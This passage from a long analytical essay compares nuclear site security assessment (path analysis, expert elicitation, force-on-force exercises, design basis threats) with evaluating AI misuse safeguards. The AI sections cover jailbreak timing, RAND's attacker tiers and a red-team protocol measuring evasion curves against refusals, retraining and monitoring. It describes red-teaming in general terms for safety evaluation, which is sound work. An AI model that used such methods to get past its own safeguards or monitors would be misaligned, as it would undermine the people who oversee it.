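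The result depends on modelling choices as well as data. In the version of EASI that Rivera and colleagues use, the guards cannot interrupt the attack if an alarm fails to reach them, even if a later sensor would have raised another. This lowers the result slightly, to 0.66. The assumption about how attackers' times vary has a larger effect. The example sets the spread at 30% of the whole remaining time, which assumes that attackers who are slow at one barrier are equally slow at all of them. Bennett and Sasser assume that the steps vary independently, so slow and fast steps partly cancel out. If each step has a spread of 30%, their assumption raises the result to 0.71.

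The pencil-and-paper method would have given a much higher answer. With fixed times, the second point is the critical one, and the chance of detection there or earlier is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. (This leaves out the small chance that the message fails to get through.) The answer would still be 0.9 if the barrier lasted 29 seconds less than expected, but it would fall to 0.5 if the barrier lasted 30 seconds less, so a site can score well even when losing one more second of delay would greatly lower its score.

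### Where the numbers come from

Some inputs have much better data than others. Testers can walk past a sensor hundreds of times without damaging it, so they can estimate its probability of detection with ordinary statistics. Guards can also repeat response exercises on different shifts. Snell (2015), in *Progress to Date on Developing the NUSAM Methodology Document*, a draft guide to assessing nuclear security, suggests using a cautious value from these exercises instead of the average, such as the response time that guards beat in 75% of them.

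Delay is much harder to measure because a test usually destroys the barrier. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets often limit testers to six or fewer repetitions, and that many tests have only one, two or three. According to Snell, analysts quite commonly have a single observation for a barrier, which they then treat as the true value.

Analysts who can't run a test look up the barrier in a library of earlier test results. Software from Sandia National Laboratories draws detection and delay values from such libraries, but Sandia warns students that they must replace these with values for their own site. The original experiments were already more than 30 years old when Rivera and colleagues wrote in 2013. If the library has no entry, an analyst may use the result for a similar barrier or adjust a known result for different conditions. Snell gives the example of the time needed to cross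 open ground, which depends on the weather, how much the attackers are carrying and whether anyone is shooting. If there is no result to adjust, experts estimate the time.

Even a real test can mislead, because testers have advantages that attackers usually lack. Rivera and colleagues note that people get faster when they repeat a test, whereas an intruder normally has one chance. Osborn, Brooks and Thompson add in *Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development* that test teams tend to be very experienced, and that engineers often show them a barrier's likely weak points before a second round. A typical attacker would therefore probably need much longer than the fastest recorded time. The specialists who attacked GPT-5.6 with "grey box" access had a similar advantage.

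### Safes rated by the minute

Safe ratings show what a timed test can establish when the conditions are clear. Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), usually known as UL 687, sorts safes by how long they resist a stated kind of attack. A TL-30 safe must withstand ordinary tools for 30 minutes. UL (2009) also lists TRTL-30, which adds cutting torches, and TXTL-60X6, which adds torches and explosives and extends the time to an hour. In classes ending in X6, testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door.

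The minutes include only the time a tool is touching the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, so a burglar who stops to change tools or listen for footsteps would need longer. Another dealer, Security Safe Store, says a TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails the test if the testers open the door or make a hole of six square inches through it.

A rating therefore specifies the attacker's tools, the parts attacked, the time and what counts as success. Most published jailbreak times lack at least one of these. A rating applies only under its stated conditions. For example, a similar standard rates vault doors from 15 minutes to two hours, but its scope, which the manufacturer Lasting Safe reproduces, excludes attacks with explosives or burning bars.

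A pass is also a censored observation, because the test ends before the safe fails. A TL-30 safe that passed might have failed in the 31st minute or lasted another five hours, and it would get the same label either way.

An estimate of how long a physical barrier delays an attacker remains useful after someone has defeated the barrier once. A burglar who has learned to open a certain safe in 40 minutes will still need much of that time for the next one, because cutting steel takes time even for someone who knows where to cut. The time someone spent finding a universal jailbreak doesn't predict how long later attackers will need, because they can copy the jailbreak.

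### Combining small tests with expert opinion

With three test results, classical statistics gives an interval so wide that it hardly helps anyone choose a door. Rivera and colleagues and Osborn and colleagues turn instead to Bayesian statistics, which combines the results with what experts already believed. The analyst expresses that belief as a probability distribution, called the prior. Bayes' rule then says that for an unknown quantity θ and data D,

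P(θ|D) ∝ P(D|θ) × P(θ).

A value of θ gets a high probability only if the experts found it plausible and it makes the observed data likely. As more data come in, the prior matters less.

For a probability, such as a sensor's chance of detecting an intruder, the arithmetic is easy. Snell describes a method in which an expert states a best estimate P* and says how many tests that opinion is worth, M. This gives a beta distribution with the parameters

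α = P* × M and β = (1 − P*) × M.

If the sensor detects X intruders in N tests, the analyst adds X to α and N − X to β, and the new average is α/(α + β). Suppose an expert expects a detection rate of 0.9 and gives this opinion the weight of ten tests, and the sensor then detects three intruders out of five. The updated estimate is (9 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.8. If the expert had given the opinion the weight of 100 tests, the estimate would be 0.89, almost unchanged. The estimate therefore depends heavily on M, which has no objectively correct value.

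Osborn and colleagues propose limiting the experts' influence. For example, an analyst might count each of four experts as half a test, so that together they count as two tests. The experts give a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for the attackers' chance of completing each step. The analyst turns each set of values into a beta distribution, updates it with any test results, and then simulates the whole attack many times, drawing the chance of completing each step at random from its distribution.

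The idea that attackers may fail at a step is new in this field. Older calculations include only the time each step takes and assume that the attackers complete it, although tools break and people get hurt. But including the chance of failure makes the result very sensitive to small differences of opinion. Osborn and colleagues describe an attack with 60 steps. If one expert gives the attackers a 0.99 probability of completing each step, their chance of completing all 60 is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If another expert puts the probability at 0.95, the chance is about 5%. Both experts would call success at any one step "likely", and no realistic number of destructive tests could establish which of them is right.

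Delay times need a different treatment because they have no upper limit. The bell curve in EASI also allows times below zero, though with a spread of 30% this happens less than once in 2,000 draws. Rivera and colleagues use the logarithm of the time, so that every time is positive. They start from experts' beliefs about its average and spread, update these with the few available test results, and combine the delays from each barrier into a distribution for the complete attack. They also discuss multiplying the times to account for fatigue, poor light and stress, which make real attackers slower than testers.

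### Ranges instead of single results

EASI allows for variation in times but still produces a single number, without any measure of confidence, as *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* points out. If the barrier in the worked example is equally likely to take 75 or 150 seconds to get through, the average probability of interruption is 0.55. A manager who sees only that figure can't know that one test of the barrier would change it to 0.43 or 0.67.

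The Japanese researchers Terao and Suzuki extended EASI to produce a range of values for the probability of interruption. Japan's atomic energy agency summarises their method (JAEA 2014). They derive the probability of detection from the physics of the sensor, which gives an alarm when its signal exceeds a threshold. The probability of detection is the share of intrusions whose signal, combined with background noise, exceeds that threshold. As with AI classifiers, a lower threshold means more false alarms. Terao and Suzuki use separate distributions for human error in passing on the alarm and for the guards' margin of time. They then calculated the probability of interruption 5,000 times for an invented attack past ten barriers, varying the inputs randomly, and plotted all the results.

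Ozkutuk and Chirayath also varied the route. They ran 100,000 simulations for each of several kinds of attacker at a hypothetical research institute where the guards need 700 seconds to respond. The average probability of interrupting the attackers was 0.86 (standard deviation 0.07) when they chose their route at random and 0.83 (standard deviation 0.06) when they knew the site's layout and protection perfectly. Help from an insider who disabled both detection and delay elements lowered the second probability to 0.73, a larger drop than perfect knowledge of the site caused.

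They also added up the price of the sensors in each simulated design. One design reached a probability of 0.98 for about $19,000, while another reached only 0.6 for $28,000. As in Bennett and Sasser's example, a sensor's position matters more than its price.

These ranges reflect only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the simulation, so they can give a false impression of how much is known. Ozkutuk and Chirayath tried three differently shaped distributions for the detection probabilities and found that the shape made little difference to the result. But changing the shape doesn't change the average, which can be far off if it comes from the wrong test or a mistaken expert. In the worked example, one wrong delay moved the result by 0.24, more than three times the standard deviation that Ozkutuk and Chirayath report.

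### Choosing which experts to believe

All these methods need experts, and experts disagree. Siser, Maris and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Expert Judgement as the Method to Obtain Delay Time*, argue that tests are too slow and expensive to cover every combination of barrier and tool. They propose getting delay times from experts and using tests only to check those estimates. They stress the need to assess the quality of the experts' judgement, because few people have the necessary specialised experience.

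Averaging several experts' estimates can give one expert most of the influence. Suppose that three experts put the chance of a failure at 10%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average is about 3.4%, and almost all of it comes from the first expert's estimate. The median is 0.1%. Osborn and colleagues consider the median reasonable when estimates differ by such large factors, and describe the average as typically very conservative.

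Structured expert judgement deals with the problem by testing the experts. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert first answers questions to which the organisers know the answers and the experts don't. For barriers, these questions could be about the results of unpublished tests. The experts answer each question with a range, such as one they are 90% sure contains the true value. With 90% ranges, an expert who judges their own uncertainty accurately should miss about one time in ten. An expert who misses five times out of ten is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with accurate ranges would do that badly only about once in 600 such tests.

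Cooke's method weights each expert by this accuracy and by how narrow their ranges are, and it may ignore the least accurate experts altogether. Accuracy counts for more, so an expert can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges. Suppose one expert thinks a barrier will last between 60 and 400 seconds and another says between 140 and 160. If the second expert missed half of the test questions, the method would rely almost entirely on the first, and the site would have to plan for a barrier that might last only a minute.

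The weights are useful only if the test questions measure the relevant expertise. Someone who accurately predicts drill times on steel doors may know nothing about how a determined group would behave at night under fire, and nobody can write test questions about attacks that have never happened. AI developers could still use the method now for part of their problem. Before a red team starts work, they could ask several specialists to predict a range for the hours it will need, then give more weight in future to those whose ranges prove accurate.

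### When cautious guesses add up

Analysts who lack data usually choose a value that favours the attacker. This is sensible for one barrier, but the bias grows with each such choice. Osborn and colleagues describe a common practice of treating the fastest test result as the average and then assuming that times can be up to 50% shorter or longer. Some analysts then use the shortest time in that range. If a barrier takes 200 seconds on average and the fastest test took 120, these analysts would use 60 seconds, less than a third of the real average.

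The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each taking 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 30%. For every step, the analyst uses a time that only one attacker in ten would beat, which is about 37 seconds. The total is then about 370 seconds instead of 600. If the steps vary independently, only about one attack in 40,000 would be that fast, because the attackers would need repeated unusual luck. Rivera and colleagues therefore find that the longest and most complicated attacks often get the least realistic times. They add that an analyst can change the estimate by describing one task as six smaller ones.

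Dividing an attack into more steps lowers the attackers' estimated chance of success, because each step is another opportunity to fail. Attackers look much less capable when the same work is divided into 60 steps instead of five. An analyst who uses cautious times and realistic failure rates may therefore overestimate both the attackers' speed and their chance of failing, with no way to tell which error is larger.

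How excessive the caution is depends on whether the steps are independent. A highly skilled team may be fast at every barrier because of its training rather than repeated luck. If speed carried over completely from one step to the next, one attack in ten would take less than 370 seconds, and the cautious figure would be reasonable. Osborn and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for such connections between steps. Independence also matters for detection. In the worked example, the first two sensors together miss 10% of intruders if they fail independently. If the second sensor fails only when the first does, perhaps because the same fault affects both, they miss 20%.

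Rivera and colleagues say that excessive caution leads many sites to pay for more guards and barriers than they can afford, partly to stop attacks that have little chance of success. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes simulation software that is meant to reduce the cost of security at power plants. One of its two main applications is to identify where a plant could use fewer staff. More realistic estimates would help sites spend money where it is most useful. But the organisations that pay for this research have a financial interest in longer delay estimates, and normal plant operation will not reveal whether a new estimate is too optimistic.

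### Paths that nobody listed

Better statistics can't make up for a route that is missing from the diagram. In one variant of the training course's sample facility, the target enclosure shares a wall with the rest of the building. An intruder can go through that wall and avoid the controlled room, which adds 18 routes to the original 72. An analyst who didn't notice the shared wall would calculate precise results for the 72 routes and leave out the 18 that bypass two layers of protection. The omission wouldn't show up in the results, even as a wider range of uncertainty, and the route listed as weakest might not be the weakest one at the facility.

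Analysts deliberately leave out some details to keep the diagram manageable. They combine similar doors, ignore differences in distance and remove layers that offer little protection. They may also have to repeat the analysis for day and night, for different weather and for times when a door is open for maintenance. Rivera and colleagues describe simulations in which attackers move randomly through a more detailed model of the site, but this kind of search may miss the best route. Analysts therefore often use a diagram to list the promising routes and a detailed simulation to examine them.

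Suppose every listed route has a probability of interruption of at least 0.9, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the attackers know an unlisted route on which no alarm would come in time. The overall probability of interruption could then be as low as 0.81. Further study of the listed routes would not show whether the one-in-ten estimate should be one in a hundred or one in two.

A building limits the number of unexpected ways in, because intruders have to cross its boundaries somewhere and an inspector can check every wall against the drawings. There is no comparable drawing of the ways to phrase a request to a language model. The AI Security Institute's seven-hour jailbreak was a new attack, so a list of known attacks from the week before would not have included it.

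## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and the choice of an assumed attacker

Path analysis estimates how likely the guards are to interrupt an attack that has already begun, not how likely an attack is. Attacks on nuclear sites are too rare for anyone to estimate that likelihood from past cases. Regulators therefore choose an attacker, assume that it will attack, and ask how well the site would cope. In the United States, they also test this with mock attacks.

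### Risk on the assumption of an attack

A complete estimate of risk would multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. Assessors who have no basis for the first number set it to one. This gives the conditional risk,

R = (1 − P(E)) × C,

where C is the harm and P(E) is the effectiveness of the site's protection, the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards then win.

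The site in the earlier worked example had a probability of interruption of 0.67. If its guards win 80% of their fights, its effectiveness is 0.54, and attackers succeed 46% of the time. Training the guards to win 90% would raise effectiveness to 0.60. The better first sensor, which raised the probability of interruption to 0.78, would raise it to 0.62. If the two cost the same, the sensor is the better purchase whether attacks come once in ten years or once in 1,000, because the probability of an attack affects both options equally. But conditional risk leaves out that probability, so a manager can't use it alone to decide whether either is worth its price, or to choose between the sensor and a safer cooling pump.

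Multiplying the two probabilities also hides a connection between them. Christian, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Methodology and Application of Physical Security Effectiveness Based on Dynamic Force-on-Force Modeling*, point out that guards who arrive early can take up defensive positions, while guards who arrive late have to fight on the move. Suppose guards interrupt 80% of attacks, half of them early and half late, and win 90% of the early fights but only 50% of the late ones. They win 70% of fights overall, so the site's effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An assessor who had only watched guards fight from prepared positions would calculate 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

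The estimated risk also depends on what counts as harm. Christian and colleagues simulated four attackers trying to destroy the backup power and pumps of a hypothetical reactor. The attackers destroyed everything they needed to in 1% of the simulations. The probability of damage to the reactor core, including from less complete attacks, was 1.3%. It fell to 0.09% when the researchers allowed for portable generators and pumps that staff could bring in afterwards. The figures are illustrative, and they imply that after the worst attacks this emergency equipment would fail to prevent damage only about once in 5,500 times, which is very optimistic given that staff would be working in a plant that armed attackers had just wrecked.

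### Who chooses the attacker

The assumed attacker comes from the design basis threat, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets for civilian nuclear plants in the United States. The commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes this threat as a set of attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. Power plants must be able to defeat sabotage that would release radiation, and two factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft. The published version describes trained attackers who are willing to kill and die and may have help from an insider, but the number of attackers is secret.

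The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in 2006, after the commission had strengthened the assumed attacker in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found the process generally logical. Specialists on the commission's staff recommended changes based on intelligence about what terrorists had shown they could do, and the final number of attackers roughly matched their advice. But the staff had also asked the nuclear industry for comments, and removed some weapons from the list after the industry objected. Officials said that further study of the intelligence explained the changes. The auditors replied that the process made it look as if the commission had based its decisions on what plants could afford to defend against, not on what terrorists could do. They recommended that a different office collect the industry's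 views, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for their decisions.

A design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about how much to demand of a private company. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) notes that the commission increased the assumed size of the attacking force after 2001 but never required plants to defend against jets or drones. A plant can meet the requirement in full and still have no defence against attacks that it leaves out. Lyman directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stricter rules.

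Even when the probability of attack is set to one, whoever draws up the threat still has to judge how likely different attacks are. A rule that plants must stop a certain number of attackers, but not twice as many, makes sense only if the larger group is much less likely to come or if someone else will deal with it. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff plan to limit how many features of the design basis threat a single mock attack may combine, and to use intelligence to focus on the most probable ones. The industry is developing the scoring system that will set the limit, subject to the staff's approval.

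### How a mock attack works

Since 2005, federal law has required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate the security of each nuclear plant at least once every three years through "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking team fights the plant's guards. *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* describes the procedure as of early 2026. Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, touring the site, studying its written defence plan and rehearsing attacks on a model of the plant. They then write the attack scenarios with help from members of the military's Special Operations Command.

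The mock attackers receive these scenarios at the end of that week, turn them into detailed plans and have two weeks to rehearse. The plant's management also receives the plans so that it can organise the exercise and prepare the simulations. Management may object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The exercise is a fair test only if the managers who have seen the plans keep them from the guards taking part.

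During the exercise, both sides fire blanks and use laser equipment that registers hits, while a second shift of guards protects the real plant. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If they simulate the destruction of the whole set, the exercise is "ineffective". If the guards save part of it, the result is "marginal", and if they protect it properly, it is "effective". If the exercise itself goes badly wrong, for example because its controllers make a serious mistake, the inspectors record the result as "indeterminate".

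A plant that lost an exercise had to correct the weakness and, where necessary, take temporary measures until it had done so. The commission also recorded a formal finding. It gave all the ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 the lowest grade, "green", meaning very low security significance. This is a surprising grade for a simulated attack that could have led to a meltdown, which is the worst result an exercise can produce. It presumably reflects the commission's confidence that the plant would correct the weakness.

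### What the results can show

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that it carried out 33 exercises in 18 inspections in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Three more did not take place, two because of bad weather and one because of a government shutdown. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

Two failures in 33 is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 20%. This interval is for the average across the tested sites and assumes they are alike. The evidence about any single site is far weaker. If a plant's guards win two independent exercises, the 95% upper bound on their chance of losing any given exercise is still 78%, by the same calculation as for a red team that never succeeds. Guards who would lose half of all such attacks would still win both exercises a quarter of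 the time.

For comparison, Lyman cites the commission's earlier programme, which had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998. The mock attackers achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 of those 57 plants (47%), even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. In 2025, at most two of 18 sites had an ineffective exercise. Lyman accepts that security has improved a great deal, and puts the recent failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year. The commission's figures fit the lower end of that range, since eight failures in eight years is at most 5.6% of inspections if 18 a year is typical.

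Some of the fall since 1998 could still reflect changes in the test. In the older programme, the commission supplied the mock attackers. Now the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, administers one of the two teams, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. Government inspectors and military advisers supervise both. But the assumed attacking force is larger than before 2001, which makes the current test harder. The published results can't separate these effects.

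### What an exercise leaves out

The guards know roughly when the mock attack will come, because inspectors visit the plant a few weeks before. Real attackers could wait for a quiet night in the holidays. They might also prefer the kind of weather that led to two cancellations in 2025, so the exercises provide the least evidence about the conditions in which cameras and patrols probably work worst.

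Safety rules and simulation also distort the fight. Controllers sometimes have to stop the action, and the mock attackers can't blow up walls. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission intend to stop testing a few tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. One is entry through an "unattended opening", a narrow passage that crosses the security boundary. The commission says that other inspections will examine such routes, and that simulating them led to unclear results. But a tactic that is hard to simulate isn't necessarily hard to carry out, and an attacker might choose it because the guards have never practised against it.

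There are only two regular teams of mock attackers, so plants may also learn the teams' habits. Other features of the exercises favour the attackers. Inspectors who have toured the site and read its defence plan help them plan, whereas a real group might need an insider to learn as much. An exercise can therefore be too easy or too hard for the guards, and the balance may differ between plants.

### Exercises and path analysis as checks on each other

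Computer analysis can cover thousands of routes in the time it takes to organise one mock attack, but it can't reveal that the guards are likely to shoot each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that observers of exercises found this danger and advised plants on how their guards should move and identify targets. It adds that exercises still reveal weaknesses that written plans don't show, even at plants already inspected several times.

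Exercises are more useful for correcting the inputs to path analysis than for confirming its final answer. Suppose an analyst predicts that the guards will stop 90% of attacks on a route, and they lose the only exercise held there. That would happen one time in ten even if the prediction were right. But if the analyst assumed that the guards need 180 seconds to reach their positions, and the exercise shows that they need 300, the analyst should recalculate every route that depends on that time. This can change the results for hundreds of attacks that no exercise will test.

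Path analysis in turn helps inspectors decide which routes to test in the few exercises they can run. A win for the guards on the route with the lowest calculated effectiveness is more reassuring than a win on a route chosen at random. But if the analyst has overlooked a way in, inspectors who rely on the same diagram may overlook it too. Inspectors can reduce this risk by touring the site themselves or by letting the mock attackers plan their own approach.

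### The changes of 2026

The commission cut the number of exercises per inspection from three to two around 2014. In January 2026 it cut the number to one, with closer observation of an exercise that the plant runs itself. The commission's staff asked in February 2026 to return to two, arguing that a single exercise may end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack or depend too much on artificial features. If a plant's guards win every exercise, the upper bound on their chance of losing is 78% after two exercises and 95% after one, so a single win rules out almost nothing.

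The commissioners kept the number at one. Their April decision, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), also gives plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the commission will stop running exercises and instead observe one that the plant conducts. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if security gets worse.

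The April decision also changes how inspectors describe the outcome, to focus the exercise on learning and correcting weaknesses. Under the staff's proposal, inspectors no longer label exercises effective or ineffective, and a lost exercise no longer counts as a violation in itself. The staff say the old labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over the scenarios. Plants may well be more open about their weaknesses when a loss has no formal consequence. But the annual report to Congress will no longer count failures, so outsiders will lose the series of results that runs from 2018 to 2025.

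Lyman considers the plan to let plants run the exercises legally dubious, because the law requires the commission to conduct the evaluations and limit conflicts of interest. He compares the result to professional wrestling, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report. The commission replied that conflicts of interest matter much less once nobody passes or fails, and that it will still provide independent oversight. Its own background paper partly supports Lyman. The paper lists three protections against such conflicts: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment from the government and scenarios written by the commission. It says the plant-run exercises the commission now observes have none of them.

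The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would abolish the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let some plants rely on the local police, with the commission's approval. Plants would still hold their own full exercise every year, but each guard would have to take part only once every three years instead of annually. The commission expects the whole rule to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, mostly for the industry.

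The proposal would also change what counts as a successful attack. Plants must now prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the new rule, they would instead have to prevent a release of radiation above a stated dose. The commission says that this suits new reactors that have no conventional core, and that existing plants can comply by continuing as they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to stop attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant could also improve its calculated effectiveness without improving its defences, because some attacks that now count as successful would no longer count.

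### The dispute over the probability of attack

Other parts of the US government have tried to estimate the number that nuclear regulators leave out. After 2001 the Department of Homeland Security had to divide money among many possible targets, and its analysts often calculated risk as

threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, usually an expert's estimate. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the objections in 2008, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. The three numbers are not independent, because attackers look for targets that are weak and valuable. If a defender strengthens one target, the probability of attack on the others may rise.

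An invented example shows how badly the formula can mislead. A successful attack on either of two sites would cause a loss of 100, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. Experts believe that 80% of attackers would choose site A. The defender's budget can lower the chance of a successful attack either to 10% at site A alone or to 30% at both sites.

| Use of the budget | Expected loss per attack if 80% still choose A | Expected loss per attack if attackers choose the weaker site |
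|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| All on site A | 18 | 50 |
| Divided between both | 30 | 30 |

With fixed probabilities, spending everything on A looks best, but the same money achieves nothing if attackers can see the new defences and move to B.

The US National Academies reached similar conclusions in two reviews. In 2008 a committee examined the department's assessment of bioterrorism, in which experts gave probabilities for the choices terrorists would make. It recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who choose whatever serves their goals, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. In 2010 a second committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as useful headings for analysis but found that simply multiplying them was inadequate for terrorism. It thought much better of the department's methods for natural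 disasters, which, unlike terrorists, don't seek out weak defences.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They argued that no single method is enough, and that a probability can express the defender's uncertainty about what an attacker will choose. An analyst can also give different probabilities for different defences, which would correct the error in the table. The alternative, a model in which attackers choose their best option, needs assumptions about what attackers want and know, and those assumptions also come from experts.

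Gerald Brown and Cox answered in 2011 that even perfectly calibrated experts may be wrong about an attacker who has different information. In an example from Lyman's essay, Al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 but decided against it, partly because its planners wrongly believed that the airspace was protected. An expert who knew the airspace was unprotected might have mistakenly assumed that Al Qaeda would find the plant an attractive target.

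Conditional risk avoids part of this problem. Within a site, analysts assume that attackers will find the weakest route, so they don't need to guess which one the attackers prefer. The method doesn't account for attackers who switch from one site to another, and it doesn't help decide how large the budget should be. Ezell and colleagues are right that somebody has to make that decision, with or without a numerical estimate. The objection is strongest when analysts keep using the same probability after the defences have changed.

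### Assumed attackers for AI

The closest thing AI has to a graded set of design basis threats is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND. It covers the theft of a model's weights and sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources they can put into one operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
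| 1 | One capable individual | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable individual | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 people with varied expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each tier has a matching security level, a set of measures that should probably stop attackers of that kind. Nevo and colleagues relied on interviews with security experts and on known attacks against other organisations, because they had no series of thefts of advanced models from which to calculate success rates. Setting out the experts' assumptions as tiers lets others dispute them but doesn't make them better founded. The tiers are also so far apart that an attacker with $100 million falls between the top two, and a developer who prepares for the lower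 one may be badly underprotected against such an attacker.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic set a similar limit in 2025, when its "ASL-3" security standard covered criminal and terrorist groups but excluded states that specifically target the company. No regulator told either company which attackers to prepare for. The auditors of 2006 worried that the nuclear industry had too much influence over which attacker it had to prepare for, and an AI developer that writes its own standard has much more influence over that choice.

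RAND's tiers fit the theft of model weights better than they fit jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's specialist needed about seven hours to defeat a leading system's safeguards against biological misuse. That is well within the several days RAND allows the amateurs in its lowest tier, but few amateurs have such skills. For jailbreaks, money and the number of people probably matter less than experience with language models and access to other people's methods. A design basis threat for misuse would also have to state how many accounts the attackers can obtain and how much they know about the weapon they want to build. The institute advises developers to state their assumptions about attackers, which partly meets this need but leaves the choice of attacker to the developer.

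The usual AI red-team exercise also differs from a force-on-force exercise because it leaves out the bans, monitoring and human investigators that correspond to a plant's guards. A closer equivalent would keep these in operation and record whether the attackers obtained what they needed before someone stopped them. A developer could run such a test far more often than a nuclear plant can run its exercises, since it needs no blank ammunition or second shift of guards. The test would still measure conditional risk for only one company's model, and attackers could switch to another, as in Cox's argument.

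## A worked argument from red-team hours to the risk of misuse

Nuclear assessors who set the probability of attack to one can compare two defences, but they can't estimate the expected annual harm. Clymer and colleagues attempt the complete calculation for AI in their example safety case of May 2025. Their hypothetical developer measures how long red-teamers need to get past its safeguards, combines this with experts' estimates of who might attack and how, and calculates the annual harm its AI assistant would add. It releases the assistant only if that figure is below a threshold.

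### From five steps to a number

The safety case builds on *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, in which the UK AI Security Institute set out a five-step procedure. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, for instance from red teams, fixed sets of harmful requests and automated attacks, and has outsiders produce or review some of that evidence. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute would like developers to show this justification to third parties and publish it, leaving out sensitive details if necessary.

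A developer could follow all five steps and still not know whether 100 hours of resistance to a red team is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a blog post about the safety case, the AI Security Institute asks which measures of a safeguard a developer should use and what values of them correspond to a given level of risk. The safety case is one answer, and the institute stresses that others are possible. A developer might instead argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards.

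### From a list of requests to a curve

The hypothetical developer worries that novices might use the assistant to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Experts compile a list of the requests such a person would make. The list should include each stage of the work in about the proportions a real attacker would need, but it doesn't have to cover every method. If the requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can substitute safer ones, provided it shows that the safeguards block the substitutes just as thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards never see the list, so they can't tailor the safeguards to it.

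Each red-teamer tries to get answers to as many requests as possible, in any order and any wording, and may combine material from several conversations into one answer. A grader scores each submission between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the answer the model would have given without safeguards. Red-teamers see their scores and can try again after a short wait. A real novice would lack this advantage, but Clymer and colleagues accept it because underestimating the safeguards is safer than overestimating them.

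The result for each red-teamer is an evasion curve, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose one red-teamer needs 30 hours for the first request and one hour for each request after that, while another needs ten hours for every request. The second does better if we measure only the time to the first success. After three requests, they have spent almost the same time, 32 and 30 hours. After 50 requests, the first has spent 79 hours and the second 500. The first has found something close to a universal jailbreak, which is visible only in the later part of the curve.

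The test also has to imitate the developer's daily retraining on new jailbreaks. A novice with a universal jailbreak could use only a few answers a day, because the laboratory work takes up the rest of the time. A red-teamer with the same jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests before the next retraining. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Three is the experts' estimate of the most a novice could use in a day. If red-teamers find few jailbreaks, the test will show little about how well retraining works, so the developer can write variations of one successful jailbreak, give them to different red-teamers and see how quickly retraining stops each one.

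In the separate test of account bans, experts adjust the measured delay to account for illegal methods that the red team can't use. Adding this delay to the main curve could overstate the total, since an attacker waiting for a new account can keep looking for jailbreaks on another company's model. The two tests also affect each other, because an undetected jailbreak doesn't lead to a ban. Clymer and colleagues therefore tell the main red team to evade monitoring as well as refusals.

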